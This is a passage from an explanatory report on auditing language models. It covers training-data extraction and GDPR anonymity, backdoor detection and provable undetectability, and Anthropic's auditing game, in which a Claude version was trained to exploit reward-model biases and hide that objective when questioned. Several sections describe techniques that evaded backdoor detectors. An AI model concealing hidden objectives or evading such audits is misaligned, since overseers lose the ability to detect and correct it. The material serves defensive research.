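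Recovering the broad composition of a corpus is more realistic. *WARP* (2026) describes a way to estimate the mix of subjects in a model's fine-tuning data from its weights before and after fine-tuning. *LLMSurgeon* (2026) estimates the training mix from a model's output alone, so it can also be used on closed models. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), even the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can reveal roughly what mix of data its developers used to build it.

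An estimate of this kind could show that a developer had used far more code than it admitted, but not that the training data contained a phone number or a few planted pages. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, for example, were far too small a share of the training data to affect an estimate of how much of it was code or news.

### Why finding a record is easier than ruling one out

One extraction can prove that a record, or a copy of it, was in the training data, if the text is too long or too unusual to guess and did not come from a web search or the prompt. It doesn't show which site the text came from or whether the developer knew the text was in the data.

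Failing to extract a record is much weaker evidence that it wasn't in the training data, because models retain traces of many records that they almost never reproduce. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 records that their attack had correctly identified as training data. The easiest one to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

If an attack fails on all of *n* randomly chosen records, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 failures that limit is 0.1%, so the attack could still work on 10,000 people in a corpus with data on ten million. The limit applies only to that attack, and a random sample may include none of the people whose details appear on dozens of sites.

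False alarms make small leaks even harder to detect. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a membership test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. On 1,000 training records, the test would produce one flag on average even if the model leaked nothing. It would produce three or more about 8% of the time by chance alone, so three flags would not clearly indicate a leak. The test could therefore miss a leak that affects several people in every thousand.

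Brännvall and colleagues want testers to check their methods on cases where they already know the answer, as laboratories do, and to report the smallest leak that each method can detect. They add that a successful attack gives a minimum for how much a model leaks, while a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy gives a maximum. Without one, a developer has no firm upper limit to report.

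### Is a model itself personal data?

This difference between proving presence and proving absence matters in European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. If a model's weights count as personal data, a company needs a legal basis to store or share them, and people may be able to demand access to their data or its erasure.

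In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in a discussion paper that language models do not contain personal data, because they store fragments of words and the mathematical relationships between them, not information about individuals. On this view, the GDPR covers training a model on personal data but not merely storing the model, and people keep their rights over what a chatbot takes in and produces.

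By contrast, Henrik Nolte, Michèle Finck and Kristof Meding argued in 2025 that some models are themselves personal data, because models can reproduce personal data from their training, word for word or in a more general form. People's rights to access, correct and erase their data would then extend to the weights, and the law could also affect websites that host models for download.

The extraction experiments are evidence against Hamburg's reasoning about storage. A compressed customer list contains no legible names either, but it is still personal data because anyone can decompress it. A better argument for Hamburg's conclusion is that most people's details are very hard, perhaps impossible, to extract from a model.

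The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous must be judged case by case. As Brännvall and colleagues summarise the opinion, such a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant for every person concerned. The board accepted tests that simulate attacks as evidence, but warned that passing them "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks".

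In July 2026 the board adopted more detailed draft rules, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (EDPB, 2026). The text may still change, as the public consultation ends on 30 October, according to the Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte (2026), Berlin's data protection commissioner, who had a leading role in the drafting. Under the draft, whether information is anonymous can depend on who holds it and what means they are reasonably likely to use. One of its three criteria, called No Inference, is especially relevant to AI models. Data meets this criterion if nobody can use it to infer something about an identifiable person that depends on that person's own data and could affect their rights or interests.

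To check the last part, the EDPB suggests comparing results with and without the person's records. Let *D* be the original dataset, *D′* the same dataset without John Smith's records, and *A* the process that turns a dataset into a model. A conclusion about Smith that follows equally well from *A*(*D*) and *A*(*D′*) comes from general patterns and doesn't violate the criterion, while one that follows only from *A*(*D*) relies on his data. By this reasoning, a model isn't personal data just because it can infer from a remark about Thanksgiving that a writer is Canadian, although the inference itself is personal data. A model that gives Smith's unlisted phone number probably fails the test. A model that fails one criterion needs further analysis and isn't automatically personal data.

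Banaei and colleagues made nearly the same comparison, but for thousands of documents at once and for only one stage of training. No developer could retrain a large model once for each person, leaving out that person's data each time. If a developer can neither make this comparison nor trace how the conclusion arose, then under the draft, the developer may argue that the conclusion could have come from general knowledge.

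A claim that a model is anonymous is therefore easier to challenge than to support. A critic may need to extract only one private person's details to cast serious doubt on it, while the developer has to show that the risk is insignificant for everyone in the data. The developer's task is possible in principle because the standard doesn't require zero risk. However, Brännvall and colleagues note that the draft doesn't specify how to design or validate a test, or how much weight to give a failed attack. The draft also doesn't mention differential privacy, and they know of no authority that has said how small that method's parameters must be.

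They describe a company that tests its model before release, finds no significant leakage on average, and later receives an erasure request from one person in the data. The original test reveals little about that person. If the company has since deleted the training data, it can't repeat the comparison with and without the person's records. If it has published the weights, it can't withdraw the copies others have downloaded, even if somebody invents a better attack.

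## Can a backdoor be found by examining the weights?

Finding a trigger by trial and error is rarely practical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁴ possible four-token triggers, or about 6 × 10¹⁸. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 200,000 years.

A tester with white-box access, meaning access to the weights, can take shortcuts: calculating which changes to an input would push the model towards a particular answer, recording the model's internal activity, or comparing its weights with those of a trusted model. These methods find many simple backdoors. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can't be found by any feasible inspection of the weights, but their proofs mostly cover models much simpler than a chatbot.

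### Provably undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier to approve or reject loans. The company wants to secretly sell a service that gets any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested. Could the bank discover this by testing the classifier?

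Whether a backdoor can be found depends on what the bank can examine. A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if an inspector who can only submit inputs and read the outputs has no feasible way to tell the model from an honestly trained one. It is *white-box undetectable* if this remains true when the inspector has the whole model, including every weight. A method is feasible here if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

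Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can put a backdoor in any classifier that others cannot detect by querying the model. Their proof that a backdoor can also be undetectable to someone who examines the weights covers only two simple kinds of network, each with a single layer of randomly chosen features. This second proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden patterns in random data, are computationally infeasible to solve.

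The white-box result holds even if the inspector also has the training data. The company can train on exactly the data the bank supplied and follow the agreed procedure, cheating only in how it picks the procedure's random numbers. Publishing the data would not expose this attack, because there is nothing wrong with the data.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) gives a stronger theorem for networks with many layers. It applies when the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers do not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. The trainer of such a network can take any input and produce a different one that gets almost the same output, which could help to fool a system that compares images.

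This backdoor is *statistically* undetectable. Honest and dishonest training produce any given set of weights with almost the same probability, so even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector. If the two distributions differed by 2%, an inspector given an honest or a backdoored network at random would identify it correctly at most 51% of the time. Honest networks of this kind also contain pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs, so the existence of such a pair doesn't show that a network has a backdoor. The dishonest trainer's advantage is being able to produce these pairs quickly.

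| Kind of undetectability | What the inspector has | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box (2022) | Answers only | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| White-box (2022) | All weights and the training data | Two kinds of network with one layer of random features | Certain lattice and pattern-finding problems are infeasible |
| Statistical (2026) | All weights and unlimited computing power | Deep networks under the three restrictions | Nothing, though the trainer's advantage depends on hard lattice problems |

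Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". That claim is broader than their white-box theorem, which covers only two kinds of network. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in one of the two, somebody without the secret key can manipulate the classifier at least as well as the person who has it, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage. They describe a 2024 construction that extends to some language models, but it is far too slow for practical use, and even the versions of those models without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled programs. No theorem yet shows that somebody could hide a backdoor this well in an ordinary chatbot, but the results rule out a method that detects every backdoor in every kind of network.

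### Can poisoned data hide a trigger as well?

In all of these proofs, the attacker trains the model or edits it directly. An attacker who can only plant text in a corpus has much less control. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this weaker attacker can't make a trigger impossible to work out.

A trigger can be a general rule, such as any request in a certain writing style, instead of a single phrase. Blocking individual triggers then doesn't work, because the attacker can always write another, so a defender needs to recover the rule. Cryptography provides rules that one person can apply easily but nobody else can work out from examples. Kaneko asked whether an attacker could install such a rule using only the labels of the poisoned data, that is, by choosing which examples get the malicious response and which get a normal one.

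The proof rests on the observation that installing a rule in this way is the same thing as learning it. Let *S* be the attacker's set of labelled examples. Train a model on *S*, and define

*h*(*x*) = 1 if the trained model misbehaves on input *x*, and 0 if it doesn't

If the backdoor works, *h* agrees with the attacker's rule on nearly every input, so the training procedure has learned the rule from the examples in *S*. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and get an equally good copy of the rule. For example, if the backdoor fails on 4% of triggers and activates on 1% of other inputs, the defender's copy should be wrong at most 4% of the time. It also follows that data poisoning can't install a rule that no feasible procedure can learn from examples.

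Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders who trained their own models to recognise triggers reached 85% to 93%. Under a harder rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, the attacker and the defender both scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had fitted at least 82% of their training examples by memorising them rather than learning the rule.

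This theorem assumes the defender already has many inputs labelled as triggers, which nobody would have unless the backdoor had already been discovered. It therefore doesn't help someone who has just downloaded a model and wonders whether it has a backdoor. It is more useful after an incident, when a company that has collected enough malicious requests could train a filter to catch new ones that follow the same rule.

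Kaneko also tried collecting the examples with an existing search tool, which proposed likely triggers for the backdoored model to label. This worked as well as having the true labels when a trigger consisted of one or two particular strings, but most runs failed when the trigger required ten. The tool was given the malicious reply in advance and searched for inputs that produced it. The theorem does not cover attackers who tailor the planted text itself to a secret key, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used this to make a trigger cryptographically hard to recover.

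### Microsoft's scanner

A scanner from Microsoft starts without any examples of the trigger. It uses three typical features of backdoored models, which Microsoft set out in its announcement:

- They tend to leak the poisoned examples from their training.
- A trigger changes their internal activity and output in a recognisable way.
- Incomplete or garbled versions of the trigger often work too.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, then collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with text that closely resembles their poisoned training examples, including the trigger, so memorisation, which is a privacy risk elsewhere, helps to find backdoors. The scanner picks out recurring strings and places pieces of them in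 front of ordinary questions. It scores each piece on how far the model processes it separately from the question, how predictable the output becomes, and how much the output differs from the model's normal answer, then tests the ten best candidates.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million weights, a single token from a longer trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

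The main test used 41 models whose backdoor made them repeat a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of them (88%) and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, which would matter to a website that hosts thousands of models. In the five cases the scanner missed, the trigger either did not appear among the recurring strings or ranked too low for the final test.

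Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested the scanner on six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, and it detected five. However, the scanner evaluated candidate triggers by checking the generated code for known vulnerabilities, so someone had to decide in advance what kind of harm to look for. A backdoor that made a model favour one company's products would need a different check.

The team made most of the test models itself by fine-tuning, and the largest had 14 billion weights. If a backdoor came from a few hundred web pages in a pretraining corpus, the poisoned examples might be harder to draw out, because those pages would not follow the chat format that the scanner uses. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use context-dependent triggers, or train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

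### Searching for a trigger when the behaviour is known

Auditors often worry about a specific behaviour, such as a model that stops refusing dangerous requests when it sees a certain phrase. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing the behaviour makes the trigger easier to find. They built about 800 backdoored models with one billion to 70 billion weights. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, call dangerous messages safe, or write negatively about everything or about one person. The tester had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean copy of the model.

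One approach was gradient search, which uses the weights to calculate which replacement tokens would make the unwanted behaviour more likely, then changes the input step by step. It never recovered a planted trigger, but it did find jailbreaks, which are strings that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Many such strings exist, so a search guided only by the behaviour can end at one of them instead of the attacker's phrase.

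A cruder approach worked better. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. The real trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and was among the top three in 17.

The tester's search in this experiment was much easier because the trigger was on the list. Even so, testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million answers. Testing every two-token combination would require about 86 billion, and finding a four-token trigger this way would be infeasible.

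False leads were also common. In one version of Qwen3 4B, 97% of random tokens made the model call a dangerous message safe, so the real trigger's first-place ranking meant little. In another, so many ordinary tokens worked that the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues found that measuring how an input affects the model's sensitivity to changes in its weights could remove most of the false leads while keeping nearly all the real triggers. They also argue that a model is suspicious in itself if almost any string can jailbreak it, though it may only have had poor safety training.

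Some triggers are too broad for this kind of search to identify exactly. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, with a success rate of up to 97%. This overlap makes the backdoor easier to find by chance, though it obscures the exact trigger. In the hardest case, the model wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no special phrase needed. A tester would have to suspect that subject before looking for the pattern.

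### Reading the weights without running the model

Running a suspicious model thousands of times is slow, and impractical for a website that has to check every upload. So some researchers have looked for traces of a backdoor in the weights alone.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) studied adapters, small files that people share to modify a large model without distributing a whole new copy. A backdoor often teaches a model one simple rule, so its changes to the weights tend to be concentrated in a few directions. The team summarised each adapter's changes in 20 numbers and trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. The classifier made no mistakes on 100 new adapters for each of three model families, half of which were poisoned.

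The test was easier than a perfect score suggests. The new poisoned adapters used the same two triggers as those in the classifier's training data, so the experiment didn't show whether the classifier would recognise different backdoors. The researchers also assumed that the attacker would not try to evade the test. The method may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites research in which a similar approach fell from an AUC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

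Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, went further in November and recovered part of the trigger itself. The method needs the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. For every token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the suspect model's changes in weights act on that token. The raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, and two unrelated clean models gave very similar rankings (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore compared each score with what is normal for that token:

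*z* = (score in the suspect model − average score in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models

A token with a score of 9 is unremarkable if clean models average 8.9, but very unusual if they average 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a *z* of 8. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" had the highest *z* out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar finalized the procedure before running the main tests. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. That can't be luck with about 50,000 tokens to choose from, but the models were small and had only six different triggers among them. Finding the trace didn't show how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

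Khilar then tested the method against an attacker who knows how it works. Several attempts to evade it failed, but two succeeded while leaving the backdoor fully effective. In one of the two, the trigger still ranked first in some parts of the network, so a better way of combining the evidence might recover it. An attacker could presumably adapt to that too.

### Comparing a suspect with a cleaner model

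Other methods compare how two models behave, or translate the difference in their weights into words. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several of these on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5 4B. Each method produced a ranked list of tokens that should reveal what the fine-tuning had changed. If a backdoor made the model talk about whales, for example, "whale" should come near the top. The best method put a token naming the hidden behaviour among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings.

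The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to notice it in a list of other tokens. As a control, they also trained models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models as in the backdoored ones. The method had detected a phrase that the model had learned to recognise, and only testing the phrase could show whether it caused bad behaviour.

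Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried two techniques for hiding a backdoor. One defeated the methods that compare outputs or internal activity, and the other defeated those that compare weights, so no single method withstood both. An auditor could combine methods, but an attacker could presumably combine hiding techniques too.

All of these comparisons assume that the original model is clean. This is reasonable when a stranger uploads a modified version of Llama. But the comparisons don't help if the planted text was in Llama's own pretraining corpus, because both versions would then share the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other would remove the evidence.

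Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid part of this problem because their trusted model can come from a different family than the suspect model. They train the trusted model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and look for those where the two models' internal activity differs most.

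In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed on them, then scored the ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the relevant groups were nearer the top. The ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for random order. For four backdoors made by other people, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random order.

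This approach doesn't need the exact trigger, since prompts on a related subject can also expose a difference. But it needs some related prompts, and the team specified a few of the groups by hand because they were close to the triggers. An auditor with no idea of the trigger might not include anything similar. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorised poison, so the two methods may suit different backdoors. They tested one deliberate evasion, which hid the signal only by weakening the backdoor.

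### Catching the trigger when somebody uses it

A company can also monitor a model's internal activity while customers use it. It then doesn't need to guess the trigger in advance, because an attacker has to supply the trigger to activate the backdoor.

One tool for finding backdoors is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which probes detected, with an AUC above 0.99, that a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Some of these probes were built from general pairs of contrasting statements unrelated to the trigger. The paper warns that the signal might not appear in another model family, or in a backdoor that an attacker had trained to evade a known probe.

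In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) give an example of the first problem. They built similar probes for a model that complied with harmful requests after a trigger. The probes could separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but not cleanly separate requests with the trigger from those without it. Harmful requests without the trigger are ordinary, and the model would refuse them, so a probe that reacts to harmfulness does not reliably indicate a backdoor.

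One method finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most and raises an alarm when the model's internal activity lines up with one of them to an unusual degree. Across nine set-ups, it flagged 93% to 100% of answers to prompts with a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. A service that handles a million requests a day could still get thousands of false alarms. The method works best when the model from before fine-tuning is available for comparison. Without it, results ranged from perfect detection to near chance.

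Researchers who already have the trigger can study how the backdoor works in more detail. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes experiments on models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Features from sparse autoencoders distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching off the most obvious one might leave the backdoor intact.

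### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

If some backdoors are undetectable, a customer might try to disable any that exist without finding them. Goldwasser and colleagues considered three defences. First, the company that trains the model could prove mathematically that it had followed the agreed procedure with fair random numbers. This would take considerably more computing than the training itself, and would work only if the customer had specified the whole procedure. Second, the customer could train the model a little further, but some of the backdoors the researchers built survive that. Third, the customer could add random noise to every input to mask the attacker's small changes. This works only if the customer knows roughly how large those changes are, and too much noise would make the model useless.

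Experiments on language models have had mixed results. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads (components that connect different parts of a text) from models with a backdoor that suppresses refusals. The backdoor's average success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models' scores on a general knowledge test also fell by about a quarter. With a backdoor for negative sentiment, removing more of the network sometimes made the behaviour more common. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes more promising results from training a model to behave well while disturbing its internal activity. This made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger, at least in the models tested.

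### How much is a clean result worth?

A scan that finds nothing is some evidence that a model is safe, but the evidence can be weak. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 downloadable models contain a backdoor. Half of the backdoors are simple ones that a scanner detects 88% of the time, as Microsoft's did in its main test, and the other half are of kinds it never detects. The scanner catches 440, so 560 remain among the 99,560 models that pass:

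Chance that a model which passes has a backdoor = 560 ÷ 99,560 ≈ 0.56%

In this example, passing the scan lowers the risk from 1% to 0.56%, but the proportions are invented and nobody knows the real ones. Attackers who know which scanner a website uses also have a reason to choose the kinds of backdoor it misses.

Examining the weights alone can therefore reveal some backdoors. Inspectors have recovered triggers from models they did not know to be backdoored, and one method did so without running the suspect model. But no existing method can certify that a model has no backdoor, and the theorems show that for some kinds of network no feasible method could.

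How hard a backdoor is to find also depends on who planted it. A stranger who can only post text on the web can't choose a developer's random numbers or edit its weights, so the undetectability theorems don't apply to that attacker's backdoor. The obstacles to finding it are practical, such as the number of possible triggers and the lack of a clean model for comparison. A dishonest developer has far more ways to hide a backdoor, so an inspector has less reason to trust a test that finds nothing. Users of closed models can't run these weight-based tests, so they have to rely on the developer to run them and report the results honestly.

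## Would publishing the training data let outsiders find these faults?

Publishing the training data would let outsiders check some things directly instead of inferring them from the model. A tester could search the corpus for somebody's phone number rather than sample the model thousands of times. Finding nothing would be evidence that the number isn't in the corpus, whereas failing to extract it from the model proves little. Researchers could retrain a small model without certain documents to see whether those documents cause a fault, and testers who had read the post-training data would know which situations to test. Zingg and colleagues add that open data lets anyone check whether a model does well on a benchmark because it trained on the questions.

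All of this assumes that the published data is complete and that the developer used it, which outsiders can't currently confirm for any large model.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a contest to test how much access helps researchers find a model's hidden objective. They trained a version of Claude to pursue such an objective and asked four teams to work out what it was. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the model learned of 52 invented biases in the reward models that score answers in post-training, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Its objective was to get high scores by exploiting these biases, whatever the user wanted, and further training taught it to hide this when questioned.

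Three teams had the weights and a sample of the training data, and all three found the model's hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts. One successful technique was to make the model write the user's next message. The model had been trained to conceal the objective only in the assistant's side of a conversation, so it sometimes revealed it when writing as the user. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that became active when the objective influenced the model, even on innocuous questions.

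Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the teams' success largely to the data samples. The game alone can't establish this, because the losing team had neither the data nor the weights. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* offers better evidence from AI agents that played the same game many times with different tools. The keys to winning were tools that examine the model's internal activity and a tool that searches the training data by meaning rather than exact wording. Single agents found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

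Auditors can find some hidden behaviours without the training data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI investigator make ten guesses about each. When the investigator could only converse with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool, which had another model write many openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped less.

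The auditing game probably overstates how much data helps when somebody has hidden a fault carefully. Marks and colleagues taught their model about the biases through documents that described them, so a search of the data could find those descriptions. An attacker has no reason to leave a description of a backdoor in the corpus. Sheshadri and colleagues also used descriptive documents to train half of their models, and those were easier to audit than the other half, even without the data.

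### Searching a corpus and tracing an answer to it

Most tools that researchers use on open corpora search for text that matches a pattern. Elazar and colleagues counted phone numbers in RedPajama this way, and Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words in Dolma. OLMoTrace, which Ai2 released in 2025, starts with a model's answer and searches for its possible sources.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it searches all 4.6 trillion tokens on which OLMo 2 32B trained. Ai2 first made an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Looking up a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the remaining entries, so about 42 comparisons are enough for 4.6 trillion. The software finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the corpus and is not part of a longer match,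 then ranks these stretches by

Commonness = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

where each *p* is the share of the corpus that a token makes up. Ten tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus score 10⁻²⁰, while five one-in-a-million tokens score 10⁻³⁰, so the shorter but rarer phrase ranks as more distinctive. OLMoTrace keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and shows up to ten source documents for each. The search took 4.5 seconds on average.

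In one example, OLMo correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. OLMoTrace showed that one step in the solution, calculating the number of ways to choose four things from ten, appeared word for word in the post-training data. The model may therefore have recalled that step instead of working it out. Nobody could have found this evidence without access to the training data.

As Liu and colleagues stress, a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. OLMoTrace also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens but fell far behind a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke up the match.

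Other methods estimate cause more directly, by calculating how the model's behaviour would change if a training example were added or removed. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* used one of these methods and found that some examples of bad advice do far more damage than others. Up to 60% of answers were misaligned after training on one selection of 5% of the bad data, but only 20% were after training on a different 5%. An auditor who only counted the bad examples would have rated the two selections equally dangerous. These calculations are practical for a fine-tuning dataset, but Liu and colleagues consider the classical version unworkable for trillions of tokens.

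### How models differ from open-source software

People often trust open-source software because anyone can inspect it. Zingg and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to language models, and that even users of a fully open model have to trust its developer to a significant degree. They base this on four differences between models and software.

A programmer can check that a program came from its published source code by rebuilding it in a controlled way and comparing the two files bit by bit. Checking a model this way would mean retraining it, which few organisations can afford. Even with the same data and code, the retrained weights would almost certainly differ from the published ones.

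Models are harder to patch than other software. Most software patches change a few lines of code, and app stores or automatic updates deliver them. Fine-tuning or unlearning often fails to remove a fault from a model, and sometimes makes the fault harder to detect. Retraining is the only certain remedy, and even a model trained on clean data can produce unsafe output. Developers also have no established way to send a fix to people who have downloaded and perhaps altered the weights.

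A security hole in a program mostly harms whoever runs it, so users have a reason to install the patch. But if a model can be prompted to explain how to make a weapon, the victims may be people who never used it. The person misusing the model will keep the faulty version, and other users' updates won't protect the victims.

Model weights and training data are harder to inspect than source code, which programmers write for other people to read. Even in code, serious bugs go unnoticed for years. Nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights, and the largest corpora are too big to examine in the necessary depth, even with software. Zingg and colleagues point out that this may also hinder attackers, who can't be sure what their planted text will do.

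The difficulty of patching and the wider impact are mainly arguments against publishing weights. A developer could publish a corpus and keep the weights secret, although no notable developer does. Limited reproducibility matters most if the developer is dishonest. An honest but careless developer would publish the real corpus, faults included, and outsiders could find many of them. Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness of data and weights doesn't meaningfully help to detect poisoned models. That is plausible for well-hidden backdoors, but the conclusion shouldn't be extended to faults such as passports left in the data or missing dialects.

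### Can anyone prove that the weights came from the data?

Retraining gives different weights partly because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. Training involves an enormous number of such sums, and different chips do them in different orders. The tiny discrepancies build up, so an outsider who gets different weights can't easily tell whether rounding or some undisclosed documents caused the difference.

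Researchers have proposed several ways around this.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | The developer saves copies of the model during training, and a checker repeats some of the stretches between them | It tolerates small differences, and a cheating developer can exploit this |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer supplies a mathematical proof that it followed the stated procedure | Producing the proof costs too much |
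| Verifiable training | The developer controls rounding so that a checker can reproduce the training | It is too demanding for the largest models |
| Attested training | A secure chip signs a record of the code, data and resulting weights | Users must trust the chip and its maker, and it has worked only for small models and fine-tuning |

Verifiable training has made the most concrete progress. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a model that the company Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens so that anyone can repeat any step of pretraining exactly. They made every type of chip add numbers in the same order and calculated each random number from a fixed starting value. At each step, the software recorded a hash that would change if any weight changed. An auditor can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published record.

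This made training about five times as expensive as an efficient conventional run, so Gensyn trained its model on only about a tenth of the data that Ai2 used for OLMo 2 1B. Gensyn's model did worse on benchmarks.

No single ordinary computer could replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. They would have to check almost all of them. If they checked a random 90%, a developer who had cheated in one step would still have a 10% chance of escaping. One step is enough to hide a lot, since each took in about 4.7 million tokens, eleven times as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. (Souly and colleagues scattered those documents through the corpus, so the same text might be less effective in a single step.)

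A successful audit would show that the published data and code produced the weights, but not that the data was clean. If the data contained a backdoor, repeating the training exactly would reproduce it. Even with clean data, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in the choice of random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved for some simple networks. As a partial remedy, Zingg and colleagues suggest that the developer publish a hash of the whole dataset, then let a public source of random numbers decide which documents to use and in what order. A developer who wanted to poison the model would probably have to plant more documents, which might make them easier to find.

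### Harmful data that looks harmless

Even a complete and genuine corpus can mislead someone who reads it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data. This is the effect behind the German-speaking model that responded to the name Michael. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) outlines the original experiment. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on lists from the teacher, none of which mentioned cats. The student sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

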